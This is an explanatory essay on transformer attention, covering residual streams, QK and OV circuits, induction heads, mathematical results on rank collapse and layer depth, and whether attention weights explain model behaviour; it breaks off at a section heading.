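# Whether Attention Organises Information Processing in Transformer Language Models

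## How a transformer moves information, and three versions of the claim

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, most often a text, through a stack of alternating layers. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and the other layers process each position separately. The design was first used for machine translation in 2017, and the language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use later versions of it.

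Attention moves information between the words of a text, so descriptions of transformers tend to treat it as central. Arora (2022), in *Some intuitions about transformers*, compares the network to a Turing machine and writes that "Attention is the instruction table". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call attention layers "dynamic routers". Such remarks can be read as nearly trivial claims or quite strong ones, and it is hard to tell which is meant without knowing what the layers compute.

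### Tokens, the residual stream and the layers

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix then assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and uses vectors of 8,192 numbers (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). At this stage the vector for "bank" is the same in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. The model also needs the order of the tokens, which designers supply either by adding position information to the vectors or by building it into the attention layers.

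From there on, each position has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream is the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. It does no processing of its own. The layers communicate through it, each reading from it with one matrix and writing to it with another, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits give the probabilities for the next token.

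An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. It uses the same weights at every position, and while processing one position it has no access to the others. Elhage and colleagues count about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters in its MLP layers. Beckmann and Queloz describe these layers as combining and recalling information. Once attention has brought "Golden Gate" into the stream at "Bridge", an MLP layer can combine the two and add the associated fact that the bridge is in San Francisco.

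An attention layer consists of several attention heads, each with its own rule for where to read and what to copy. The heads of a layer run in parallel and each adds its output to the stream independently of the others. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each one an attention block followed by an MLP block. (Words like "read", "search" and "copy" are the usual shorthand in this field. What happens is matrix multiplication.)

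### One head, worked by hand

A head multiplies every stream vector by three matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. Stack the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V, and write d for the length of a query or key. The head then computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. This gives one score per pair of positions, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d keeps these scores in a workable range. Serret notes that if the entries of a query and a key vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1. Softmax then exponentiates every score and divides each result by the total for its row, so the weights in each row are positive and add up to 1. This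 table of weights is the head's attention pattern. Multiplying it by V averages the values according to those weights.

GPT-style language models also use a causal mask. Before the softmax, the model adds minus infinity to every score that links a position to a later one. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight and information flows only forwards through the text.

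Take a head at the third token of a text, with d = 4, and suppose that the query there has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the keys of the first, second and third tokens. Dividing by 2 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three values are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the output is

0.665 × (1,0) + 0.245 × (0,1) + 0.090 × (1,1) = (0.755, 0.335)

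Reversing the scores to 0, 1 and 2, with the same values, changes the output to (0.755, 0.910). The first number stays the same because the two values that swapped weights both have a 1 in that position, while the second number nearly triples. The head combined the same three values both times, but in different proportions.

Elhage and colleagues turned this observation into a way of taking heads apart. What a head adds to position i is

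Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, A is the attention pattern, W_V is the matrix that forms the values, and W_O is the matrix that writes the result back into the stream. The query and key matrices appear only as a product inside A. Together they make up the QK circuit, which sets where the head reads. The value and output matrices appear only as a product outside A. They make up the OV circuit, which sets what the head copies and how that information is changed. Either circuit can vary while the other stays the same. Reversing the scores changed the QK side. If we instead keep the original attention weights and change the OV side, so that the value matrix swaps the two coordinates of every value, the output is (0.335, 0.755).

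The separation is algebraically exact, but retrieval depends on both halves, because a head must read from the right place and then write something that favours the right answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* makes this point about heads that fetch answers from a long text.

A thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues suggests how much depends on the QK side. They imagine running a one-layer model with no MLP layer, recording its attention patterns, then running it again with the patterns frozen at those values. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity in this small model comes from the choice of where to read. MLP layers add their own nonlinearity, so extending this conclusion to a full-sized model requires further argument.

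### What a head can reach, and when

As Beckmann and Queloz explain, a head reads the streams as they stand when its layer begins, because the network processes all the positions in parallel, one layer at a time. If layer 20 computes a value at position 4, position 10 can read it only from layer 21 onwards, even though position 4 comes earlier in the text. The essay *information flow in transformers* describes the resulting trade-off, in which the more processing a value needs, the later other positions get access to it.

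This matters for questions with two hops, such as who is married to the singer of a certain song. The model has to find the singer before the spouse. If it finds the singer only in a late layer, too few layers may remain to find the spouse. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites work by Biran and colleagues (2024) in which routing the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of such failures. A standard transformer cannot do this within a single pass. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) presents a variant that gives later positions access to all the layers of earlier ones at once, and it outperformed the ordinary transformer in that paper's comparisons.

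According to Arora, a model with 12 layers is limited to 12 chances to move information, even if it has 144 heads. In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky formally relate attention layers to rounds of communication between machines that work in parallel. Designers fix the number and sequence of layers before training starts, and these choices determine much of the order in which things can happen. Any claim that attention sets the order has to account for this.

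### Induction: two heads that work together

The best-understood case of heads in different layers building on each other is induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The rule "find the last place where this token occurred and repeat what came next" gives that answer, and two heads are enough to carry it out.

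The first step happens at the word "Sally". A previous-token head in an earlier layer reads from the position just before and writes into the stream at "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt". It does this whether or not "Aunt" appears again.

The second step happens in a later layer, at the second "Aunt", and is carried out by the induction head proper. The head's query comes from the current token, "Aunt", and is matched against keys that come from the information about preceding tokens. The best match is at "Sally", so the head reads from that position and its OV circuit raises the logit for "Sally" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues observed that if the current token has not occurred before, the head puts its attention weight on the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

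The steps cannot happen in the same layer. Before the previous-token head has written anything, the stream at "Sally" contains only "Sally" and perhaps a position, so a key computed there has no information about "Aunt". Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. The one-layer models used a cruder method, in which heads raise the probability of a token that appeared earlier wherever general statistics make it a plausible successor to the current one, regardless of what followed the current token last time.

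The output of one head can feed into a later head's keys, queries or values, which Elhage and colleagues call K-, Q- and V-composition. K- and Q-composition change where the later head reads, while V-composition changes what it copies and makes the pair behave much like a single head with a longer reach. In the small model they studied, most of the composition was K-composition with the previous-token head, although after fixing a software bug they reported that two of the induction heads also used a head that reads several tokens back.

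The mechanism does not depend on which tokens are involved. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this to define induction heads in models of any size. They show the model a random sequence of tokens twice, and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random sequences are a hard test because statistics about which words usually follow which don't help predict them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the matching was less literal than the definition suggests. It relied partly on features, which are directions in the model's vectors that represent recognisable concepts, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

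### Three claims

With the machinery in view, the remark that attention organises a transformer's processing comes apart into three claims of very different strength.

The **transport claim** is that attention is the route by which content from one token position reaches another. This is true by construction in a standard transformer, because every other component (the embedding, the MLP layers, the normalisation steps and the final conversion to logits) acts on one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a "zero-layer" transformer, which embeds a token and converts it straight into logits. It cannot move information between positions, so it can at best learn which token tends to follow which.

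A little information also moves between positions without attention when a model writes text, because each token it produces becomes the input at the next position. A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits, while a residual stream holds 8,192 numbers. The transport claim is also specific to the transformer architecture. Other networks combine positions by convolution or recurrence, and the general term for any operation that does this, whether or not its weights depend on the input, is token mixing. The transport claim is only that token mixing in a transformer happens in the attention layers, and nobody disputes it.

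The **selection claim** is that attention selects which content moves where based on each input, and that the model depends on that selection. Transport does not imply selection. If the head in the worked example gave each of the three tokens a weight of one third for every text, it would output (0.667, 0.667), which combines content from all three positions without selecting among them. Real heads compute their patterns from the content of each input (input-dependent attention), so the first part of the claim holds almost by definition. Whether the model depends on the selection is an open question, because a pattern can vary between texts without much effect on the model's predictions, and a head can also produce nearly the same pattern every time.

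The **coordination claim** is that attention, more than other components, determines which computations happen across the model and in what order. Arora's "instruction table" is a version of it. This claim is harder to establish than the selection claim because it is comparative. Showing that attention patterns matter a great deal is not enough, since the MLP layers might matter just as much. The claim also faces a difficulty in principle, because a head's pattern depends on the residual streams, and every earlier layer, including the MLP layers, has written to those streams. In the Aunt Sally case, the induction head reads from "Sally" because of something an earlier head put there, but in another case the decisive entry might come from an MLP layer. The contents of the stream may therefore determine where a head reads, in which case attention looks more like the means of carrying out a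 decision than the source of it.

### What evidence would bear on them

Researchers test such claims by intervening on a model and measuring the effects. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with zero or an average, to see what the model loses. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) ablated induction heads that copy single tokens, and their models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on another input, or from an altered run on the same input, to test whether that value causes a difference in the output. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely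 tokens.

This list does not include inspecting attention patterns. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026), a mathematical study of a much simplified attention model, points out that in its setting attention can be concentrated and active without any useful information surviving, so a computational benefit has to be shown through task performance and controlled interventions. The two disputed claims are therefore tested by changing the pattern and observing the effect.

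| Claim | A result that would support it | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Replacing each input's attention patterns with fixed or average ones raises perplexity sharply or spoils the answers | The same replacement leaves perplexity and answers almost unchanged |
| Coordination | Exchanging attention patterns between two runs switches which operation the model performs, and comparable changes to other components, with the patterns held fixed, do not | Changes to MLP outputs or to the residual stream switch the operation while the patterns stay fixed, or the patterns merely pass on a choice already present in the stream |

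*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports an experiment of the first kind, which replaced every attention head with its average behaviour over a large body of text. The average depends on the token types involved but not on the particular context. The experiment was repeated at successive stages of training in Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the replacement left the loss on real text unchanged. Around the time induction appears, the original and averaged models began to diverge, and the gap widened from there. On this test, then, the selection claim is false early in training and becomes true later. Part of the later gap may arise because replacing every head at once also gives later layers inputs unlike those they received in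 training.

A second complication with selection is that a model that has learned to use input-dependent patterns may fail without them, while a model trained from the start with fixed patterns performs adequately. Together, these results would show that the first model depends on selection even though the task doesn't require it. The claim as stated is about the model's dependence.

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) come close to the table's test for coordination. They studied looped transformers, which pass their streams through the same small block of layers several times. The models' main task was to follow arrows from node to node in a graph. After one model had reached a node in six loops, they tried to make it move either one or two steps further in one extra loop. They left the block's weights unchanged and trained a linear map to adjust the streams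 just before that loop. The map acts on each position separately, so it cannot itself look anything up in the graph. With one map, the model moved one step in 99.6% of cases, against 48.2% without it, and with another it moved two steps in 98.2%.

The next experiments tested how the adjusted streams produced the change. Patching only the attention patterns from the adjusted run into an unadjusted one raised one-step accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, averaged over three models. The reverse patch lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. In Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, patching the patterns alone gave 248 correct answers out of 256 on a task about people passing letters to one another, compared with 251 for the full adjustment and none without it.

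A further patching experiment showed that the patterns carry a location but not the content stored there. Suppose that in run 1 the model is at node C, and the arrow from C leads to D. In run 2 it is at node A, and the arrows lead from A to B and from C to E. Patching run 1's pattern into run 2 should make the head read run 2's entry for C, so that the model answers E. Patching in the head's whole output should instead carry over run 1's answer, D. The graph models gave E in 77.8% of cases after the pattern patch and D in 80.9% after the output patch. The corresponding figures for Ouro were 71.1% and 93.8%. These results show the split between the QK and OV circuits operating in trained models.

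Attention patterns can therefore be a large part of how a model comes to perform one operation rather than another. This is strong evidence for selection. It is less favourable to coordination, because the experiments set these patterns by changing the residual streams without using attention. But the experimenters added the linear map themselves, and it is a separate question which of a model's own components write the entries that steer its heads in ordinary use.

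## What mathematical results say attention can and must do

A mathematician can remove a component from a transformer's equations and prove what the remaining components do. Isolating components this way is harder in a trained model, because its layers have adapted to one another. The proofs are relevant mainly to the coordination claim, since they show what attention does by itself and how many attention layers certain tasks need.

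### Attention by itself

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied a network of attention layers with no MLP layers or skip connections. Skip connections are the additions that make the residual stream a running sum, so without them each layer's output replaces the stream. They proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, the vectors at all positions of such a network approach the same vector as the number of layers grows. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1. After a collapse, all the values are the same, so every attention pattern gives the same output and attention cannot select between positions.

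This is partly because a head outputs an average, and repeated averaging brings values closer together. Suppose two positions hold the numbers 0 and 10, and at each step each position keeps 70% of its own number and adds 30% of the other's. The numbers become 3 and 7, then 4.2 and 5.8. With fixed weights like these, the gap shrinks by the same factor every time.

Attention can collapse much faster than that, because its weights depend on the vectors. Each position's vector can be written as a shared vector plus a deviation. Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax output, so one position's pattern differs from another's only through a product of two deviations, one from the query and one from the key. If the deviations are small, all positions have almost the same pattern and compute almost the same average. The remaining difference between their outputs is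 this product times the deviation in the values. A deviation of size r therefore becomes at most c·r³ after one layer. The constant c is 4wH/√d, where w bounds the size of the weight matrices, H is the number of heads and d is the length of a query. If c is 1 and the deviation starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and below 0.00000001 after three.

The theorem guarantees collapse only when the weights and deviations are small enough, but Dong and colleagues observed it more widely. When they removed the skip connections from three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the positions converged rapidly in all three. Keeping the MLP layers did not seem to help, although they caution that without skip connections those layers receive inputs very unlike the ones in training.

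Skip connections counteract the collapse because they let a vector pass through the whole network without entering any head. The formal result is weak because it shows only that some choices of weights avoid collapse, and its example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention contributes nothing. MLP layers can slow the collapse by magnifying small differences. In the bound, this multiplies c by the largest factor by which an MLP layer can magnify a difference.

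The same paper found that in small trained models with six layers, routes through a single head predicted fairly well (over 80% accuracy on a memorisation task), while routes through many heads did little better than guessing. This is weaker evidence against the coordination claim than it appears, because the method of counting heads follows only the values. An induction head that copies a token's embedding counts as a route through one head, even though an earlier head determined where it reads.

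### Tokens as particles

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens as particles on a sphere and the layers as time. Normalisation keeps the vectors at a fixed length, which is why a sphere is a reasonable idealisation. In the simplest version there are no MLP layers, and the query, key and value matrices all leave a vector unchanged. Particle i then moves according to

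dxᵢ/dt = P(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ), with Aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

Here P removes the part of the motion that would take the particle off the sphere. Every particle moves towards a weighted average of all the particles, and a larger β gives nearby particles more of the weight.

In three or more dimensions, for any β ≥ 0 and almost any starting arrangement, all the particles converge to one point. Rigollet (2025) sketches the proof in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*. The particles' motion always increases an energy, and for this kind of energy, they must eventually settle. Every resting arrangement except the single cluster is unstable, and the starting arrangements that lead to an unstable one have probability zero.

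A model that ended there would predict the same next token everywhere, which real models don't do. Geshkovski and colleagues explain this by showing that the last stage is very slow. Well-separated groups contract in a time proportional to β, then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with β. A network with a limited number of layers could therefore stop with several clusters remaining. In *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025) also found an earlier stage, in which a large number of tokens falls onto a low-dimensional subspace. In a trained ALBERT model, which uses the same weights in every layer, the vectors of a Wikipedia paragraph became steadily more alike over 24 layers, and more so when the layers ran 48 times.

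This model collapses despite its skip connections. That is compatible with the result of Dong and colleagues, which shows only that some weights avoid collapse. Other weights and assumptions change the outcome. In Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, the kind of limit depends on the value matrix, and the starting tokens determine where the clusters lie. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) describes a model in which tokens do not attend to themselves, and finds a large family of resting states with many clusters when the dimension and the number of tokens grow together. Placing normalisation before the attention layer, as GPT and Llama models do, slows the final convergence from exponential to roughly 1/t².

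Long texts bring another difficulty, because softmax divides its weight among more tokens. Rigollet analyses n tokens in which every pair has the same dot product ρ, with scores multiplied by γ log n. For 1,000 tokens and ρ = 0.5, each token puts 3% of its weight on itself if γ is 1, 50% if γ is 2 and 97% if γ is 3. When γ is 1, the head averages nearly the whole text and the outputs become alike. When γ is 3, each token attends almost only to itself, so little information moves between tokens. The layer mixes information and keeps the tokens distinct only near the threshold γ = 1/(1−ρ), which is 2 here. Useful selection over a long text therefore needs scores on the right scale, which softmax alone doesn't provide.

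Adding MLP layers to the particle model can change where the tokens end up. Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026), in *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, start from the fact that an average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them. The strength of attention's push on a token is therefore limited by how much the value matrix can stretch a vector. An MLP layer that pushes harder than this limit towards a chosen point will bring the tokens close to that point from almost any starting position, whatever the attention weights. For some attention weights, no MLP layer that pushes less hard than the limit can do this.

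They then compared the two quantities in nanoGPT, Pythia-410M and TinyLlama. The strongest MLP push they could find was often about as large as the ceiling on attention, and exceeded it in several early layers of nanoGPT and some middle and late layers of Pythia. Both figures are extremes, however, and their further experiments suggest that the MLP push dominates only in small regions of the vector space. It is unclear how often ordinary text falls there. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026) finds that adding MLP layers generally makes the resting states discrete, even where attention alone would permit continuous ones, so MLP layers do not simply undo the clustering.

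These results are consistent with the transport claim, because even an MLP layer with a very strong effect moves no information between tokens. They do count against a strong reading of the coordination claim. A head can select only among vectors that still differ, and in these models attention tends to remove the differences, while skip connections preserve them and MLP layers can enlarge them. What an attention layer accomplishes therefore depends on how well the other components have kept the vectors distinct.

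### How many layers a chain of lookups needs

Other results concern what attention can compute with the best possible support from the rest of the network. Induction is the simplest case. The two-step method needs two layers. *InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that to perform induction by any method, a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one. With two layers, the necessary size grows only logarithmically.

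Sanford and colleagues also studied a longer version, k-hop lookup, which applies the induction rule k times. For k = 2 and the string "adcada", the lookup starts from the final "a" at position 6. The previous "a" is at position 4, and "d" follows it at position 5. The previous "d" is at position 2, and "c" follows it at position 3, so the answer is "c".

A transformer can find it in three layers:

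1. Every position records the token before it.
2. Every position looks for the latest position, up to its own, whose preceding token matches its current token. Position 6 finds position 5, and at the same time position 5 finds position 3.
3. Position 6 reads from position 5 what position 5 has just found, which is position 3 and its token "c".

The second step reduces the number of layers needed because all positions do their lookups at once, including those whose results aren't needed yet. Each further layer can then double the distance, since a position that stores where two hops lead can read the next two hops from there. Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers with one head each are enough for k hops. For 16 hops, that is 6 layers, compared with 17 when taking one hop per layer.

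They also argue that depth of order log k is necessary. Their proof shows that a group of machines, each with limited memory, can simulate a transformer in a number of communication rounds proportional to its depth. A much shallower solution would therefore let such machines tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 in far fewer than log N rounds, which would contradict a widely used conjecture. The bound depends on that conjecture, and it also requires vectors much shorter than the text, since otherwise one position could collect the entire text and work out the answer locally.

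The result shows that the number of attention layers limits how many dependent lookups fit into one pass. It is not evidence that attention matters more than the MLP layers in organising processing. The theory assumes that each position can compute any function of its own vector and that only communication between positions is limited, so communication was bound to be the bottleneck.

### Three ways for information to spread

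Yu and colleagues do put a price on the MLP layers. Their framework, published in May 2026, gives every position at every layer a set of input positions whose content it may still hold. At the start the set contains only the position itself. Attention can enlarge it by three mechanisms:

- **Maximum retrieval:** a head reads from the position with the highest score.
- **Global aggregation:** a head combines the whole text into one vector.
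- **Fixed positions:** a head reads from places chosen by position alone, whatever tokens are there.

Only maximum retrieval requires selection in the sense of the selection claim. A one-head model trained to add up the first three items in a list of ten used the fixed-position mechanism. Its head gave each of the three items a weight of one third on every input, so it transported information without selecting it.

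MLP layers need more parameters to recover tokens when more of them are packed into a vector. For m tokens of dimension p in a vector of length E, the framework's estimate of the number of parameters needed for an error of at most ε grows roughly as (1/ε)^(mp/E). Global aggregation therefore requires many parameters once the text is long compared with the vector.

Reading an item other than the maximum also takes many parameters. Suppose a head's scores rise with the size of the items, and the task is to return the second largest of T items. Raising the second item's weight relative to the smaller ones tends to favour the first item even more, so the head cannot isolate the second. For the k-th largest, with k at least 2, the number of MLP parameters must grow at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power (T−k)/(n+1) − 1, where n is the length of the head's output. A transformer can still read the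 second-largest item if another head, with different queries and keys, gives that token the highest score.

The paper's depth separation uses a different task, measuring how close a list of vectors comes to containing an exactly opposite pair. In a two-layer model, the first layer finds the vector most nearly opposite to each token's vector, and the second picks the best of these results. This takes only one head per layer and a parameter count of order 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. A one-layer model with H heads and T tokens needs a parameter count of at least order (1/ε)^((T−H−1)/(H(n+1)+1) − 1). For T = 100, H = 1 and n = 6, the exponent is 11.25, so halving ε multiplies the one-layer bound by about 2,400 but only doubles the two-layer estimate.

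The proof is a counting argument. There are far more possible lists than distinguishable outputs of the attention layer, so two lists with different answers must produce almost the same vector. The MLP layer then has to magnify the tiny difference between them. Because the theorem limits the size of each weight, the layer needs a great many weights to do this.

Yu and colleagues tested the framework's predictions by training two-layer models. One target was a sum of D separate maxima over pairs of tokens, with D between 2 and 6. Models with D heads in each layer had errors around 0.00001, and removing one head from either layer raised the error by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. On a target that requires comparing three tokens at once, all the models they tried failed as the list grew, and extra heads or longer vectors made almost no difference. The tasks are synthetic, and Yu and colleagues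 acknowledge that the relevance of the three mechanisms to real language models needs further validation.

### What a proof leaves open

The lower bounds in these papers apply to both trained and untrained models, as long as the assumptions about size, precision and weights hold. The constructions use weights chosen by hand, and training may arrive at different ones. A 17-layer model could solve a 16-hop problem by doubling or by taking one hop per layer, and it would give the same answers either way, so finding out which method it learned requires examining the model itself. Sanford and colleagues did this for transformers trained on k-hop lookup and report that the models learned something similar to the paper's construction.

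The proofs concern tasks that a model must solve for every possible input. A language model can do well on most natural text without meeting that standard, so it may not need the general procedure. For example, it could answer a two-hop question about the spouse of a song's singer from a memorised link between the song and the spouse, without looking up the singer.

The same gap appears in statistical accounts of attention. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out assumptions under which a head's output is exactly a Bayesian posterior mean, an average over possible sources weighted by their probability given the evidence. It is not known whether trained models satisfy these assumptions. Even if they do, the average may not contain the information needed to predict the next token. When a proof shows that attention can route information in a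 certain way, researchers still have to test whether a trained model does so by examining its heads and intervening on them.

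## What attention patterns look like, and why looking is not enough

Attention weights are easy to inspect. An open model can output the attention pattern of every head, and plotting one takes a few lines of code. Older recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running internal state, had nothing as easy to read.

Many of the plots seemed to show grammatical relations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, report that Clark and colleagues (2019) found heads with distinct syntactic roles in BERT, a transformer without a causal mask. Some heads linked verbs to their direct objects ("baked" and "cake"), some pronouns to the people they refer to ("her" and "lawyer"), and others determiners to nouns.

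Other heads, such as the previous-token head used in induction, have little to do with grammar. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) examines a BERT head that often puts almost all its weight on full stops, commas and the marker that separates two sentences. In GPT-style models, the most common target of this kind is the first token of the text.

Attention patterns often vary systematically with the content of the text, as the selection claim predicts, but a plot of the weights cannot show whether the model depends on them.

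### One head across many texts

Even as descriptions, these findings depend on which text a researcher chooses. A head that links verbs to objects in sentences about baking may do something else in computer code. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for viewing a head's behaviour across a broad sample of text.

A script runs the model over a dataset and records every head's attention patterns, along with summary scores such as how often the head performs literal induction. The user picks a head with an extreme score and browses example texts, grouped by the largest attention weight in each. For any pair of tokens, the tool can break the attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. It does the same for what the head copies. Luger and colleagues used it on four types of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

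One is an induction head that matches by sound. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The feature breakdown shows that the QK circuit matches the "ee" sound at the ends of the two lines, while the OV circuit copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

Another head was already known to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text it also connects the pieces of split words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret", and the pieces of years, attending from "776" back to "1". The head's queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters for the three behaviours, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that one head does three unrelated jobs. They then varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither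 the attention patterns nor the feature breakdowns had revealed.

A head known for picking answers to multiple-choice questions turned out to be more general. None of its strongest examples contained such a question. It seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as the right answer, a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single behaviour, but they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

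The last case is the biggest problem for anyone reading patterns by eye. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a real laugh, with a weight of 0.87. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

They traced this to an earlier head, which had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia into the stream at "a". The later head responds to places that don't belong together. It was tested on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country. When one of the cities was foreign, the country's name attended most to that city 98% of the time. Nobody could have learned from the later head's pattern alone that information about Zambia had moved to "a".

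### Is attention an explanation?

In 2019, researchers disputed whether an attention pattern matters to the model's answer. As Kadem and Zheng describe it, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights very different from the ones a model had learned could produce the same predictions. If two very different patterns lead to the same answer, neither can be the unique reason for it. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the highest weights often changed little.

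Wiegreffe and Pinter replied by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which correctly describe what the model uses. An attention pattern can be one without being the other. On this view, Jain and Wallace had shown that plausible patterns may be unfaithful, but had not settled whether attention matters in a given model.

Most of the models in this dispute were not transformers. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) took their design for classifying single texts from Jain and Wallace and from Wiegreffe and Pinter. In this design, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions, and a single attention layer then averages the resulting vectors for a classifier. The recurrent network has already moved information between words before the attention layer acts.

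Vashishth and colleagues compared such models on several tasks, giving every word equal weight either throughout training and testing or only at test time. Three of their results for recurrent models are:

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying film reviews (IMDB, accuracy) | 90.7% | 89.9% | 84.4% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI, accuracy) | 75.7% | 33.9% | 32.8% |
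| Translating image captions (Multi30k, BLEU score) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

They explain the first row by arguing that attention over a single text works as a gate. Each word's score depends only on its own vector and on learned weights that are the same for every text, so the layer raises or lowers each word's contribution without comparing the word to a question or a second sentence.

The second row is less informative than it looks, because the classifier in these models receives only a weighted average of the first sentence, and the second sentence affects only the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes all information about the second sentence, and accuracy falls to about chance for three labels. This result shows that attention was the only route for that information, which is closer to the transport claim than to the selection claim.

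The translation result is a fairer test of selection. With equal weights, the model still receives the whole source sentence, but as the same average at every step. The model trained with learned weights depended on selection much more than the task required. It scored almost nothing when those weights were made equal, while a model trained with equal weights from the start kept about two thirds of the normal score.

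Vashishth and colleagues also tested transformers, using BERT for the classification and sentence-pair tasks and the original transformer design for translation. Shuffling the attention weights in more and more layers of the trained models substantially damaged performance on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. Jain and Wallace's result is therefore weak evidence about transformers, where attention moves information in every layer. Part of the damage may come from later layers receiving unfamiliar inputs, as with Adler and colleagues' averaged heads.

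A smaller experiment illustrates Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction. Annotators judged whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. For the recurrent model on film reviews, they said yes in 84% of cases with the learned weights and 12% with shuffled ones. The learned weights therefore looked like good explanations, but the model's accuracy depended little on them, falling only from 91% to 84% after shuffling.

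### Large weights with small effects

A more basic reason to distrust attention weights is that they only partly determine a head's output. Position j contributes its weight multiplied by the vector W_O W_V xⱼ, so a large weight on a very short vector adds very little.

In the worked example from the first section, the three tokens had exponentiated scores of 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and the head's output was (0.755, 0.335). Suppose we add a fourth token with an exponentiated score of 100 and a value of (0,0). It takes 90% of the weight, so a plot would show the head reading almost entirely from this token. But its value adds nothing to the output, which is now (0.075, 0.033) and comes entirely from the three tokens that share the remaining 10%.

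The usual remedy, value-norm correction, multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. The correction can be large in trained models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's values are much shorter than those of other tokens, and Bondarenko and colleagues found small values at the separators and punctuation marks that their BERT head attended to most. To find clusters of behaviour, HeadVis similarly selects token pairs by the size of the head's output, not by attention weight alone.

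The corrected figure measures what a head writes, which may still differ from its effect on the answer. Contributions from two positions can cancel, and later layers may not use what the head added.

### How a head does nothing

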